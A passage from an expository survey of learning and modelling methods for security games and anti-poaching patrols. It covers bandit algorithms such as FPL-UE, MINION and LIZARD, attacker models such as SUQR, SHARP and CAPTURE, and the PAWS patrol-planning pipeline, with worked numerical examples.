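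The defender can describe each allocation by its payoffs against each type. In the example with two types, coverage of 1/2 becomes the pair (−1/2, −1/2), and 3/4 becomes (−1/4, −3/4). The defender's average payoff is the average of the two numbers, weighted by each type's share, so it is linear in these pairs even though it jumps when coverage passes a switch point. The defender can therefore use existing algorithms for linear bandit problems, which learn from the payoff in every round. Regret then grows with the square root of T, apart from a logarithmic factor. Over a million rounds, the square root is 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the two-thirds power.

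Later work extends this result to more realistic attackers. The table leaves out logarithms and all factors other than T.

| Work | Attackers | What the defender must know | Regret, full-information | Regret, target-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balcan and colleagues, 2015 | One per round, in any order | Payoffs of every type | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Bernasconi and colleagues | One per round, in any order | Payoffs of every type | Not needed | √T |
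| Harris and colleagues | One per round; either the attackers or the conditions are random | Payoffs of every type under all conditions | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Balcan and colleagues, 2025 | One per round; either the attackers or the conditions are random | Payoffs of every type under all conditions | Not needed | √T |
| Personnat and colleagues | Several per round, at random | Payoffs of every type of each attacker | √T | √T |
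| Chen and colleagues | Several per round, in any order, hitting varying numbers of targets | Payoffs of every type, and the most attackers and targets per attacker | √T | √T |

### Weather, seasons and other side information

When the defender can see conditions such as the weather before it chooses an allocation, Harris and colleagues use different methods depending on whether the attackers or the conditions are random. If attackers come at random from a fixed but unknown mix, the defender can count how often each type has appeared and use the best allocation for the observed mix under the current conditions. It needs no random draw, because nobody is arranging the order of attackers to exploit it. If the conditions are random but the attackers come in any order, the defender uses multiplicative weights, giving a weight to each rule for responding to the conditions rather than to each allocation.

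Learning fails if an adversary controls both the attackers and the conditions, because it can use the conditions to hide a pattern. Suppose type 1 comes whenever a river is above a certain mark and type 2 whenever it is below. A defender who knew the mark would lose 1/4 to type 1 and 1/2 to type 2, or 3/8 on average if the two types came equally often. But an adversary can always set the river at a level where the defender can't yet tell which side of the mark it is on. The defender can then do no better than guess, and it loses 1/2 per round. No adversary sets the level of a real river, so rangers whose conditions depend only on the weather can reasonably treat them as random.

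With target-only feedback, Harris and colleagues' method uses blocks and lets only the defender's payoffs depend on the conditions. Balcan and colleagues (2025) remove both limits with a version of the linear method. When attackers arrive at random, the defender keeps a range of plausible mixes of types and chooses the allocation that would do best under the most favourable mix.

In the example with two types, suppose the defender has narrowed the share of type 1 to between 0.4 and 0.7. With coverage of 3/4, the defender would lose 0.40 if the share were 0.7, which is less than the certain loss of 0.50 at 1/2, so it tries 3/4. The attacks that follow narrow the range. If the upper end falls below 0.5, even the most favourable mix no longer justifies 3/4, and the defender switches to 1/2. It needs no separate tests, because it gives up an allocation only after the evidence has ruled it out.

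The 2025 paper also considers a defender who doesn't know its own payoffs, for instance how much damage an attack does in different conditions. The same growth in regret is possible if those payoffs depend linearly on the conditions, but the bound then also grows with the number of conditions, targets and pure allocations. The computation can again take exponential time, though it gets easier when several types want the same things on a given day, as when heavy rain leaves all poachers with only one usable road. The method did better than random choice in simulations with four types, four actions for each side and 200 rounds, but these games are far smaller than one that models a park. The method also did better than Harris and colleagues' algorithm in a separate comparison where the conditions didn't affect the attackers' payoffs.

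### Several attackers at once

If ten poachers enter a park in the same week and each can be one of three types, there are 59,049 possible combinations of types. A method that treated every combination as a separate type would learn very slowly. Personnat and colleagues show that the defender can often avoid this. They assume that the combination of types comes at random from a fixed distribution, and that each attacker's payoff doesn't depend on what the other attackers do.

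If the attackers' types are independent, the defender needs to know only the frequency of each type for each poacher, which is 30 numbers. With full-information feedback, regret is then at most about √(30T), ignoring logarithms and constants. If the types are linked, for example because poachers from one village all come on market days, the defender may have to learn about combinations of types. The bound then depends on the smaller of the number of combinations and the number of pure allocations.

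The map of responses also stays manageable when the defender has few pure allocations. With one guard and two targets, each type of each poacher has one switch point. Thirty such types divide the possible coverage into at most 31 regions, although they could conceivably choose between A and B in about a billion ways. With target-only feedback, the defender can estimate the best payoff in each region separately. A large park may have trillions of pure allocations, which makes this bound too large to be useful. The alternative bound grows with the number of combinations of types, so large groups of poachers remain a problem when nobody can identify them.

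### Attacks that vary in intensity

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption that attackers come at random. Up to C attackers arrive in each round, and each hits between one and F targets. An attacker who can hit three targets chooses the three with the highest expected payoffs.

With full-information feedback, the defender learns every attacker's type and the number of targets he hit. The defender counts how often each combination of type and number of targets occurs, adds random noise to the counts, and computes the best allocation for the noisy counts. Regret is at most 4CF√(K(F + 1)T), where C is the maximum number of attackers, F is the maximum number of targets each can hit, K is the number of types and T is the number of rounds. With up to five attackers, two targets each, three types and 500 rounds, this is about 2,700 out of a possible 10,000. Chen and colleagues compute the allocation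 with a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. On the larger games they tested, solving this program with standard software was much faster than checking every combination of responses.

With target-only feedback, the defender sees only the number of attacks on each target. Suppose that, in the example with two types, it covers A with probability 5/8 and counts five attacks on A and three on B. These attacks could have come from five attackers of type 1 and three of type 2, or from two attackers of type 1 who hit only A and three attackers of either type who hit both targets.

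The defender doesn't have to decide between these explanations. Under the first, the defender would have lost 5 × 1/4 + 3 × 3/4 = 3.5 with coverage of 3/4. Under the second, the loss would have been 2 × 1/4 for the single attacks plus 1 for each of the three double attacks, which is also 3.5. The two groups would have caused the same loss at any coverage between 1/2 and 3/4.

Chen and colleagues' algorithm relies on such relationships. It picks a small set of basis allocations whose payoffs determine the payoffs of all the other candidates. In each round, the defender

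1. draws a candidate according to its weights, or, with a small probability, one of the basis allocations;
2. counts the attacks on each target and works out its total payoff;
3. uses this one number to estimate what every basis allocation would have earned, and from these what every candidate would have earned;
4. updates the weights before the next round.

When a defender has one guard and 25 targets, and faces one attacker per round who is one of three types and hits one target, the sharper of the two bounds falls below the largest possible regret after about 1,300 rounds, with constants included. The bound for the 2015 block method takes about 230,000 rounds. After 500 rounds, the sharper bound is still about 1,600, although regret can be at most 1,000. A network team that changed its allocation every hour would reach 1,300 rounds in under two months, but weekly patrols would take 25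 years.

Chen and colleagues also prove that regret can't grow more slowly than the square root of T, even with full-information feedback. In a small game with two targets and one type, any algorithm has regret of at least 0.14 × √T per attacker on some sequence of attacks, or about 3 over 500 rounds. The gap between 3 and 1,600 is partly because the games differ in size, but much better guarantees may still be possible over the horizons that matter to rangers.

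### Carrying experience from one game to another

A defender with too few rounds in one park might use what it learned in an earlier one. Researchers call this meta-learning, and Harris and colleagues mention earlier work of this kind in which the game changes after a fixed number of rounds. A defender using multiplicative weights can do this by starting with larger weights on the candidates that did well in the earlier park.

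With unequal starting weights, the guarantee depends on the logarithm of 1/s instead of the logarithm of the number of candidates, where s is the best candidate's share of the starting weight. With 10,000 candidates, 500 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, equal weights guarantee regret of at most about 136. If the candidate that turns out best starts with 10 per cent of the weight, the bound falls to about 68.

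Trusting the first park is risky. If the defender sets its speed of learning expecting the best candidate to start with 10 per cent of the weight, but the best candidate in the new park starts with only a millionth, the guarantee worsens to about 237. The defender can limit the damage by dividing half of the starting weight equally among all the candidates.

The weights carry over directly only if both games have the same candidates. The two parks must have the same possible allocations and the same list of attacker types with the same payoffs. The types may appear in different proportions, and the rangers may value the targets differently. If poachers in one park sell ivory and those in the other hunt for food, their switch points differ, and the weights from the first park refer to the wrong allocations.

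## Learning from what patrols find, without a model of the attacker

Rangers in a new park have no experience to carry over from an earlier one. They may also have no list of poacher types, so they can't use methods like Chen and colleagues', which require every type's payoffs. Usually they have only visited-target feedback, because they find a snare only by walking close to it. They can still learn which places are worth patrolling by treating each place as an option in a bandit problem and recording what they find there.

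A defender's record of finds depends on where it has chosen to look. Suppose a team can visit one of two valleys each day. It would find snares on 30 per cent of visits to the first valley and 60 per cent of visits to the second. The team visits each once, and from then on goes wherever its average is higher. With probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, it finds snares in the first valley and nothing in the second. It then never returns to the second valley, because its average there stays at zero while its average in the first stays above zero. On average, it finds snares half as often as it would in the second valley, and it can't learn this from its own records.

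Returning to the place with the best record is called exploitation, and trying other places to learn about them is called exploration. In *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, Xu and colleagues say they first planned to send patrols wherever their predictions were most uncertain, but conservation experts told them that rangers couldn't spare time purely for gathering data.

### Following the perturbed leader

FPL-UE, short for "follow the perturbed leader with uniform exploration", assumes almost nothing about the attacker. It comes from *Playing Repeated Security Games with No Prior Knowledge*, which Xu and colleagues published in 2016. (Its lead author is Haifeng Xu, while Lily Xu led *Dual-Mandate Patrols*.)

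A patrol's reward at an attacked target is the difference between the defender's covered and uncovered payoffs there. The defender observes the reward on the spot, so it doesn't need to know the payoffs beforehand. For each target, it keeps an estimate of the total reward it would have collected by being there in every round so far. In each round, the defender

1. decides at random, with a small probability γ, whether to explore, and if so picks a target at random and uses a patrol that covers it;
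2. otherwise adds a random amount to every target's estimate and chooses the patrol with the highest total;
3. sends out the patrol and records the reward at each target it visits;
4. repeats the random choice in steps 1 and 2 on a computer, without sending anyone out, and counts how many tries it takes for each visited target to come up;
5. multiplies each reward by that count and adds the result to the target's estimate.

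The random amounts in step 2 keep the defender from being predictable, much as the imaginary attackers did in Daskalakis and Syrgkanis's algorithm. Step 4 is Neu and Bartók's technique, geometric resampling. A target that the defender visits one round in five takes five tries on average to come up, so a find there counts five times. This makes up for the four rounds in five when nobody was there to see an attack. The program stops after a fixed number of tries in case a target never comes up.

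Here are two rounds with one team and four targets. Every find is worth 1, the random amounts average 4, and γ is 0.1. By chance, the defender doesn't explore in either round.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: estimate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1: random amount | 2.1 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Round 1: total | 2.1 | **5.3** | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Round 2: estimate | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
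| Round 2: random amount | 6.2 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Round 2: total | **6.2** | 5.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Estimate after round 2 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In round 1, only the random amounts determine which target the team visits, and each target has a one in four chance. The team goes to target 2 and finds a snare. Suppose target 2 first comes up on the fourth simulated try, so its estimate rises to 4.

In round 2, target 2 has about a 54 per cent chance of a visit and each of the others about 15 per cent. The random amounts favour target 1, so the team goes there and finds a snare too. A target with a 15 per cent chance takes six or seven tries on average to be picked. If it takes seven, target 1's estimate rises to 7 and overtakes target 2's, although the team has found one snare at each. If the team had found nothing, no estimate would have changed.

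Neu and Bartók's original method has no exploration step, so the chance of visiting a neglected target can fall almost to zero. The defender is then unlikely to notice if attackers move there. Step 1 prevents this by keeping the chance of visiting each of the n targets at γ/n or more.

### What FPL-UE guarantees

With k resources, n targets and at most m attacks per round, the paper bounds FPL-UE's external regret on the order of √(T k m × min(k, m) × log n) over T rounds. For a park with 25 patrol areas, one team, one attack a day and 500 days, the team explores about one day in 22 under the recommended settings. The regret bound, including constants, is then about 116 finds out of a possible 500.

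One step of the published proof needs repair. It assumes that the estimated rewards in a single round never add up to more than m. The actual rewards never do, but the estimates can be much larger because the defender calculates them by multiplying the actual rewards by the number of tries.

The guarantee fails if attackers can find out where the patrol is today, for example if a villager tells poachers which way the rangers went this morning.

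The setting allows for an attacker who can work out the coverage probabilities, but low external regret may not help the defender much against him. In the game with one guard, a defender who eliminated external regret lost twice as much as under the best commitment.

Xu and colleagues also compare FPL-UE with an ideal defender who knows each attack in advance. If the defender can choose any k of the n targets, FPL-UE collects at least k/n of the ideal defender's reward, minus a term that grows with √T. This guarantee is weak because a defender who chose k targets at random every day would collect that share too.

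The simulations with 100 targets and ten resources are more informative. They covered five kinds of attacker, with one, five or 15 attacks per round. The main comparison was with SUQR, a behaviour model that predicts how likely people are to attack each target. SUQR had large advantages, since it had access to the attacker's payoffs and was refitted every round to all past attacks, including those at unvisited targets.

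Even so, SUQR did only slightly better than FPL-UE against attackers who chose targets at random or roughly as the model assumes. It had no clear advantage against the other attackers, and did slightly worse against one who best-responded to the defender's past average coverage. Neu and Bartók's method failed to converge within 1,000 rounds against this attacker and against one who never changed targets. Each published plot shows a single randomly generated game, so readers can't tell how much the gaps vary from game to game.

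### Patrol routes and a second adviser

A ranger team can't visit four distant cells in a morning, even if those cells have the highest estimates. In *Don't Put All Your Strategies in One Basket*, Gholami, Yadav and colleagues (2019) adapt FPL-UE for a team that walks between neighbouring cells and must return to its starting post. They call this version MINION-sm.

Their program makes one copy of the park map for each time step and links every cell to the cells the team could reach by the next step. A patrol is then a path through the copies, and the program can quickly find the path with the highest total of estimates and random amounts. To explore, it picks a random cell and time and sends the team on a route that passes through that cell at that time. With 25 cells and six time steps, the defender keeps 150 estimates.

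MINION-sm starts with no data, although many parks have years of patrol records. Those records may be misleading. Patrols in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda have covered some areas heavily and others hardly at all, and rangers generally stay near their posts or where access is easy. A model trained on such records may be accurate near the posts and wrong elsewhere, and the defender can't easily tell beforehand where it will be wrong.

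MINION, the full method, therefore chooses between the learner and the trained model. The defender first tries each for a few rounds. In each later round, it adds a random amount to each one's average reward so far, uses the one with the higher total, and updates the averages. Gholami and colleagues give a guarantee that MINION does nearly as well as the trained model or the best fixed patrol, whichever is better.

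They tested it over 200 rounds in a park of 25 cells. When poachers attacked each cell with a fixed probability, the trained model did better than MINION-sm if its predictions were off by 0.1 on average, and worse if they were off by 0.2 or 0.4. MINION did best in all these cases. When poachers responded to past patrols, MINION-sm did best. MINION did worse because it still relied partly on the trained model, whose predictions never changed. If the trained model's average reward falls after a good start, poachers may be adapting.

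MINION-sm also assumes that rangers detect every attack at the cells they visit. A team that walks past a hidden snare would record nothing there, and the estimate for that cell would be too low.

### Hours as options

FPL-UE and MINION-sm learn about each target separately. LIZARD, the algorithm in *Dual-Mandate Patrols*, also uses the fact that longer searches find more and that similar places tend to give similar results. Each of its options is a number of patrol hours in one cell. The reward is 1 if the rangers find signs of an attack there that day and 0 otherwise, so an option's average reward is the chance that it leads to a find. With 100 cells and ten levels of effort, the defender has 1,000 options to learn about instead of 10^100 complete plans.

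Each day, the defender

1. takes the average reward of every option and adds an allowance for uncertainty, √(3 log t / 2n), where t is the day and n is the number of times rangers have used the option;
2. lowers this upper confidence bound if the bound for a similar option implies a tighter limit;
3. chooses the hours for each cell that give the highest sum of bounds within the total hours available;
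4. records what the rangers find and repeats the calculation the next day.

An option that rangers have seldom tried has a large allowance for uncertainty, so the defender may still choose it when its estimated value is low. The allowance shrinks each time rangers try the option, and the defender drops it once the estimate plus the allowance is too low to justify choosing it.

To see how step 2 works, suppose rangers have searched cell P for one hour on many days, and its bound for one hour is 0.15. They have never visited cell Q, but its terrain and animals are so similar that the two cells' chances of a find can differ by at most 0.10. An extra hour in either cell raises the chance by at most 0.30. The bounds are then

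| Cell | One hour | Two hours |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Without the comparison with P, the defender would know much less about Q. The rule also works from long searches to short ones, because if two hours in a cell have a bound of 0.20, one hour can't have a higher one. (The published formula subtracts the two levels of effort in the wrong order, so anyone who implements it should check this step.)

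Step 3 is an integer program with one yes-or-no variable for each level of effort in each cell. Exactly one level, which may be zero, must be selected per cell. If the rangers have two hours for P and Q, splitting them between the cells gives a sum of 0.40, both hours in P give 0.45, and both in Q give 0.55. The rangers therefore search Q for two hours. If they keep finding nothing, Q's bound falls and they move on.

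The defender has to set a limit in advance on how quickly rewards can change from one cell to another. If the limit is too high, the comparisons become useless and learning slows down. Raising it from 1 to 2 hurt performance in the experiments. If the limit is too low, a good cell surrounded by poor ones gets a bound that is too low, and rangers may never visit it. The defender would discover this error only if someone found snares there by chance.

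LIZARD isn't strictly a no-regret algorithm if the levels of effort are fixed, because the best plan may require an amount of effort between two levels. A version that keeps halving the steps between levels has regret on the order of T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Xu and colleagues tested the fixed version because rangers can follow an instruction to search for 30 minutes, but not one as precise as 21.3634 minutes.

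### The test on data from Srepok

The simulator used a classifier trained on patrol records from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary to predict how likely rangers are to detect poaching in a cell, given the cell's features and the effort they spend there. The simulated park had 25 or 100 cells of one square kilometre each and up to ten ranger teams. The results are averages over 30 runs, each of which lasted 500 days and began with 50 days of past records.

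A score of 0 means the defender did no better than one who picks the plan that looks best in the 50 days of records and never changes it. A score of 100 means the defender matched the best possible plan. The scores below are for day 500.

| Cells | Teams | LIZARD | CUCB | Zooming | MINION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 93.1 | 57.1 | −5.5 | −39.3 |
| 25 | 5 | 70.6 | 68.3 | 40.8 | −10.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 82.7 | 50.9 | −36.0 | −14.4 |
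| 100 | 10 | 71.9 | 49.4 | −22.7 | −13.7 |

CUCB also keeps an upper confidence bound for each option but doesn't compare similar options, so LIZARD's lead over it mostly reflects the value of that comparison. The lead almost disappears with 25 cells and five teams, probably because that many teams can soon learn about every cell directly. Zooming does use similarity, but it treats a whole day's plan as a single option.

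With 25 cells and one team, LIZARD had reached 79.5 by day 200, compared with 45.0 for CUCB. These scores measure only the reward at that point in the run, not what the defender lost while learning. LIZARD did less well on artificial data, scoring between 38 and 55 on day 500, but it still beat the other methods.

The tested algorithm explores much less than the one in the proofs. The researchers replaced 3 log t in the allowance with 0.1 for LIZARD, CUCB and zooming, because this worked better over 500 days. For an option that rangers have used ten times by day 500, this reduces the allowance from 0.97, which is too large to be useful for a probability, to 0.07. The proofs therefore give no guarantee for the version that produced these scores.

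MINION scored below zero in every setting, so a park would have done better to follow its 50 days of records. The comparison favors LIZARD, because in the simulator, similar cells have similar rewards and poachers never change their habits. MINION's learner is designed to guard against attackers who might change at any time, which is wasted effort here.

Recent work on bandit problems aims for a single algorithm that performs well whether rewards are random or set by an adversary, a property called "best of both worlds". *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader Approaches Best-of-Both-Worlds for the m-Set Semi-Bandit Problems* (2025) and *A Further Efficient Algorithm with Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for m-Set Semi-Bandit Problem* (2026) study a learner who picks m options from a longer list and sees the result of each one picked. This matches the choice facing a defender with m guards who can each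 protect any target, but not the choice of a patrol route.

### Learning from past patrols

Records alone are a poor basis for patrols unless a park has a great many. In the Srepok simulator, a defender who only exploited its records would need about six years of data to accurately protect the ten most important of 100 cells. A defender with less data can use its records as a starting point for a learning algorithm.

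Old patrol records can make the algorithm waste time on bad cells if it treats them as patrols it made itself. Suppose a day's patrol in cell A has a 0.1 chance of a find, and cell B never has anything. Rangers have patrolled A 1,000 times and B not at all. With the original formula, A's allowance for uncertainty is small because it has had so many visits, while B's is large. The defender therefore goes to B day after day, until B's bound falls below A's after about 225 visits. Rangers usually patrol where they expect to find something, so records often cover good cells at length and bad ones not at all.

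LIZARD avoids this by using the old records to calculate average rewards but not to shrink the allowances. A and B then start with equal allowances, and A is ahead because its average is better. Even without this change, the problem nearly disappears with the smaller allowance used in the experiments, since the defender would leave B after about five visits. In LIZARD's tests, past records helped at first but made almost no difference after day 40.

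With a different algorithm, the same kind of record can keep the defender returning to a place it already knows. In *Artificial Replay*, Banerjee, Sinclair and colleagues (2022) gave 1,000 past records to information-directed sampling, which weighs an option's expected reward against how uncertain that reward is. One mediocre option had so many records that almost no uncertainty about its value remained, and the algorithm chose it permanently.

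Their alternative uses an old record only when the algorithm proposes the option that record covers. After each proposal, the defender checks the records for an unused result for that option. If there is one, the algorithm learns from it and proposes again. If not, the defender tries the option for real. With this method, information-directed sampling no longer got stuck. In a test with ten options and 1,000 records, the algorithm used 117 records before its first real choice and 396 by the end of 1,000 rounds.

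If extra data about other options never changes an algorithm's current choice, this procedure leads to the same choices as loading all the records at the start, but with less computation. Many methods based on upper confidence bounds meet this condition if their bounds can only go down.

Banerjee and colleagues also find that, for their version of the upper confidence bound method, only records of poor options reduce regret, because they spare the defender from trying those options. Ignoring constants, a defender with 500 rounds ahead needs about 620 records of an option to rule it out if its average reward is 0.1 below the best. Rangers who mainly patrol known trouble spots therefore collect the least useful data.

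The researchers tested the procedure on patrols in Murchison Falls from 2015 to 2017, which recorded 180,677 GPS points. It did as well as loading all the records and clearly better than ignoring them. But direct signs of poaching were so rare that the researchers counted any sighting of wildlife or human activity as a find. The test therefore measures how well the procedure finds things worth recording, only a few of which were snares.

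Neither approach can correct flawed records. If rangers wrote reports only on days when they found something, every cell would look better to patrol than it is. Records also go out of date. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) points out that staffing, land use and the prices of wildlife products change, so some parks with 20 years of patrol data have much less than 20 years of useful data. Borrowing records from other parks doesn't solve the problem, because their poachers and landscapes differ.

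### Poachers who react to patrols

LIZARD assumes that the chance of a find in a cell depends only on the cell's features and the hours rangers spend there that day. But *Generative AI Against Poaching* cites research that found patrols reduce poaching in a cell and push some of it into neighbouring cells. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (2021) makes the chance of an attack depend on earlier patrols, using a deterrent effect estimated from data.

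An algorithm that averages over all past visits reacts slowly when poachers leave. Suppose rangers found snares on 50 of their first 100 visits to a valley, and then the poachers moved away. The average stays above 0.3 for another 66 visits, even though the rangers find nothing. Ignoring the allowances for uncertainty, the algorithm would rank a neighbouring valley with a 0.3 chance of a find lower throughout that time. A defender can watch for such changes by comparing the last few weeks' finds in each cell with the long-run average.

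FPL-UE doesn't assume that attackers stay the same, but its benchmark is a single fixed patrol, and its estimates add up all rewards since the first round. So a valley that was once full of snares keeps its high estimate until another valley's estimate overtakes it.

Some methods learn how the poachers react. In *Learning to Play Sequential Games versus Unknown Opponents* (2020), rangers commit to a patrol strategy, and simulated poachers observe it before choosing a location. The rangers start without a model of the poachers and build one as they go. This approach did better than a standard bandit method that tried to learn the reward of each strategy directly. The patrols concentrated on cells with many animals near the poachers' starting point, although the rangers hadn't known where that point was.

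*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) tests a similar idea in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. The defender chooses among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and the poacher chooses among 23 targets, favouring the ones that are more attractive under the current patrols. From these choices, the defender learns how much the poacher values each target and can adapt its patrols. But the defender sees which target the poacher chose in every round (target-only feedback), and real rangers would need aircraft, cameras or informants to get that information.

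### Finding snares and preventing them

FPL-UE, MINION and LIZARD all learn to find attacks, but finding more attacks doesn't necessarily mean there is less poaching. Suppose one patrol plan deters all poaching, so the defender loses nothing. Under another, poachers set 30 snares a month and rangers find ten. If the defender loses 1 for each snare they miss, the second plan loses 20 a month. All three algorithms would still favour it, because it earns ten rewards for the snares found and the first plan earns none.

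In FPL-UE, this happens even though the defender's payoff includes the damage from attacks it misses. Regret compares two patrols against the same attacks, so the part of the damage that doesn't depend on the patrol cancels out. That is reasonable if patrols can't affect the number of attacks, but if they deter poachers, the part that cancels out may be the most important one.

A defender who wants to reward prevention has to estimate how many attacks a patrol stopped, because patrols can't observe those. The defender could instead judge patrols by the number of animals. *Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* models the wildlife population in each target, which increases through natural growth and decreases through poaching. But planning with such a model requires predicting how poachers will respond to patrols, which FPL-UE and LIZARD were designed to avoid.

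## Predicting poachers from patrol records and planning on the prediction

Parks with years of patrol records usually try to predict where poachers will attack. Analysts fit a model of where attacks occur, given the terrain, the season and past patrols, and then look for patrols that would do well if the model were right. The approach suits a park where many poachers have similar habits, because analysts can fit one model to data on all of them. The model can also estimate the risk in a cell that rangers seldom visit by comparing it with cells they know well.

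### Quantal response and SUQR

The first models of this kind came from laboratory games. Quantal response is the standard model of a noisy attacker:

q_i = exp(λ U_a(i)) / Σ exp(λ U_a(j)), summed over all targets j

Here q_i is the probability of an attack on target i, and λ measures how reliably the attacker chooses well. If λ is 0, he picks at random, and as λ grows, his choice approaches a best response.

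Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept this formula but doubted that people multiply payoffs by probabilities. In their model, subjective utility quantal response (SUQR), a weighted sum takes the place of λU_a(i):

w_1 × coverage probability + w_2 × reward if uncovered + w_3 × penalty if covered

They estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten versions of an online game with eight targets and three guards. The weights that made the players' choices most probable were −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, the models make very different predictions for two targets:

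| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage probability | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Reward if uncovered | 8 | 3 |
| Penalty if covered | −4 | −2 |
| Expected payoff | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Weighted sum in SUQR | −1.58 | −1.16 |
| Attack probability, best response | 1 | 0 |
| Attack probability, quantal response with λ = 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Attack probability, SUQR | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For SUQR, the calculation for A is e^−1.58 / (e^−1.58 + e^−1.16) = 0.40. The large negative weight on coverage means these players avoided guards more than their expected payoffs justified. Adding ten percentage points of coverage to a target cuts the odds of an attack there by 63 per cent, and the target's reward would have to rise by about 2.7 to offset this.

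In 100 other versions of the game, the players' choices were statistically consistent with SUQR in 51 and with quantal response in only eight. SUQR was a much better model, but it failed in about half the versions.

To plan against SUQR, the defender chooses the coverage that maximizes Σ q_i U_d(i). The attack probabilities change smoothly with coverage, without a sudden jump at a tie. Nguyen and colleagues compared such plans with MATCH, a method that limits how much the defender can lose when an attacker makes a mistake, without modelling behaviour. Across 22 games, the SUQR plan did significantly better in 13 and worse in one. After the researchers gave MATCH SUQR's weighted sum for attacker utility and tuned it, the SUQR plan did better in five games and worse in three. Most of the original advantage seems to have come from a better description of what attackers want, which a cautious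 method like MATCH can also use.

### SHARP and attackers who remember what worked

SUQR predicts the same behaviour whether a poacher's last snare caught a hippo or was found by rangers. In *A Game of Thrones* (2015), Kar, Fang and colleagues tested whether people behave this way. They paid volunteers to play poachers on a map of 25 cells with nine rangers, over five rounds across several weeks. Among players who had succeeded in one round, 75 per cent chose a similar cell in the next, compared with 52 per cent of those who had failed. Cells counted as similar if they had similar coverage, animal density, penalties and distance from the player's starting point.

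Their model, SHARP, adjusts for this. It scores each kind of cell in each round as (successes − failures) / (successes + failures), so three successes and one failure give 0.5, and averages the scores over the rounds. A high average increases the weight on animals and reduces the weights on coverage and distance. In one of the researchers' examples, every attack on a kind of cell succeeds in the first round, and the adjustment roughly triples the odds of an attack there in the second. The adjustment is small at first and grows as players see more combinations of coverage and animals. For combinations they haven't seen, SHARP uses the scores of the five most similar ones.

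SHARP also corrects for how people perceive probabilities. When the researchers fitted plain SUQR to the first round, the weight on coverage came out positive, as if poachers liked rangers. The best plan against such attackers would post the rangers at the same cells every day and leave the rest open. The players had in fact avoided heavily guarded cells but paid little attention to differences among lightly guarded ones. SHARP therefore replaces the coverage probability p with

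δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

With δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, coverage of 25 per cent counts as 14 per cent, and coverage of 75 per cent as 97 per cent.

The experiment shows how much harm a learned model can do early on. Every defender used maximin in the first round, and those with a learned model switched to it in the second. On one map, the defender's average payoff in the second round was −0.18 for maximin, −0.10 for SHARP and −5.26 for SUQR with the corrected probabilities. Early anti-poaching software used a version of SUQR that learns separate weights for each attack, and this version did worst over the five rounds. More players in the first round wouldn't have helped much, because they would all have seen the same few combinations of coverage and animals.

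Rangers would struggle to use SHARP as it stands, because it needs a count of successful attacks. The game's software recorded every successful attack, but rangers in a park often don't find the snares that succeed.

### Missed snares and CAPTURE

A patrol can miss snares in a cell it visits. Suppose 20 per cent of cells contain snares, and a patrol that visits one of these cells finds them 40 per cent of the time. Out of 100 visits, 20 are to cells with snares, and patrols find them on eight of those visits. Patrols find nothing on the other 92 visits, but 12 of those are to cells with snares, so a cell where a patrol found nothing still has a 13 per cent chance of containing them. After three visits without a find, with the same chance of detection each time, the chance is still about 5 per cent.

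A model that treats clean visits as proof of absence would put the risk at 8 per cent instead of 20. It can also rank cells wrongly. If 20 per cent of cells in both grassland and forest have snares, but rangers find 60 per cent of the snares in grassland and 20 per cent in forest, they will record finds on 12 per cent of grassland visits and 4 per cent of forest visits. Patrols planned with the model would then go to the grassland, even though the risk is the same in both.

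Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016) built *CAPTURE* to separate the two questions. One layer of the model gives the probability that poachers attack a cell, based on whether they attacked it in the previous period, the rangers' coverage and the cell's features. The other gives the probability that rangers find signs of an attack if there was one:

P(find | attack) = coverage probability × P(detection | attack and patrol)

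Both layers use features such as slope, habitat, animal density and distance to roads, rivers and villages. The model assumes that rangers may miss an attack but never report one that didn't happen. Unlike SUQR, it predicts each cell separately, so it doesn't need the number of poachers as an input.

Nobody observes the attacks directly, so the fitting procedure alternates between two steps. It first uses its current estimates and the rangers' findings to compute the probability that each cell was attacked in each period. It then re-estimates both layers as if those probabilities were data, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting values, so the researchers run the procedure many times.

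A total count of finds is not enough to separate the layers. Finds on 8 per cent of visits could mean snares in 20 per cent of cells and a 40 per cent detection rate, or snares in 10 per cent of cells and an 80 per cent rate. Repeat visits can distinguish the two cases. If rangers visit every cell twice, they would find snares both times in 3.2 per cent of cells in the first case and 6.4 per cent in the second. But rangers remove the snares they find, which makes a clean second visit more likely and can cause the model to overestimate how often rangers miss snares.

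CAPTURE was fitted to 12 years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. It uses one set of parameters for the whole park, a limitation that Gholami, Ford and colleagues point out in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*. According to *Generative AI Against Poaching*, later researchers found CAPTURE brittle in practice and got more accurate predictions in less time from ensembles of decision trees.

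### The PAWS pipeline

The best-known system for parks is PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which has both predicted poaching and planned patrols in field trials. Its first version relied on SUQR. The version in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) works from patrol records in five steps:

1. Divide the park into cells of one square kilometre and list each cell's features and past patrol effort.
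2. Mark each cell and period as positive if rangers found signs of poaching there, and negative if they patrolled and found none.
3. Train several models on different selections of the records.
4. Combine them to predict, for each cell and level of effort, the chance of a find and the uncertainty of that prediction.
5. Search for patrol routes that collect the highest total score, after a deduction for uncertainty.

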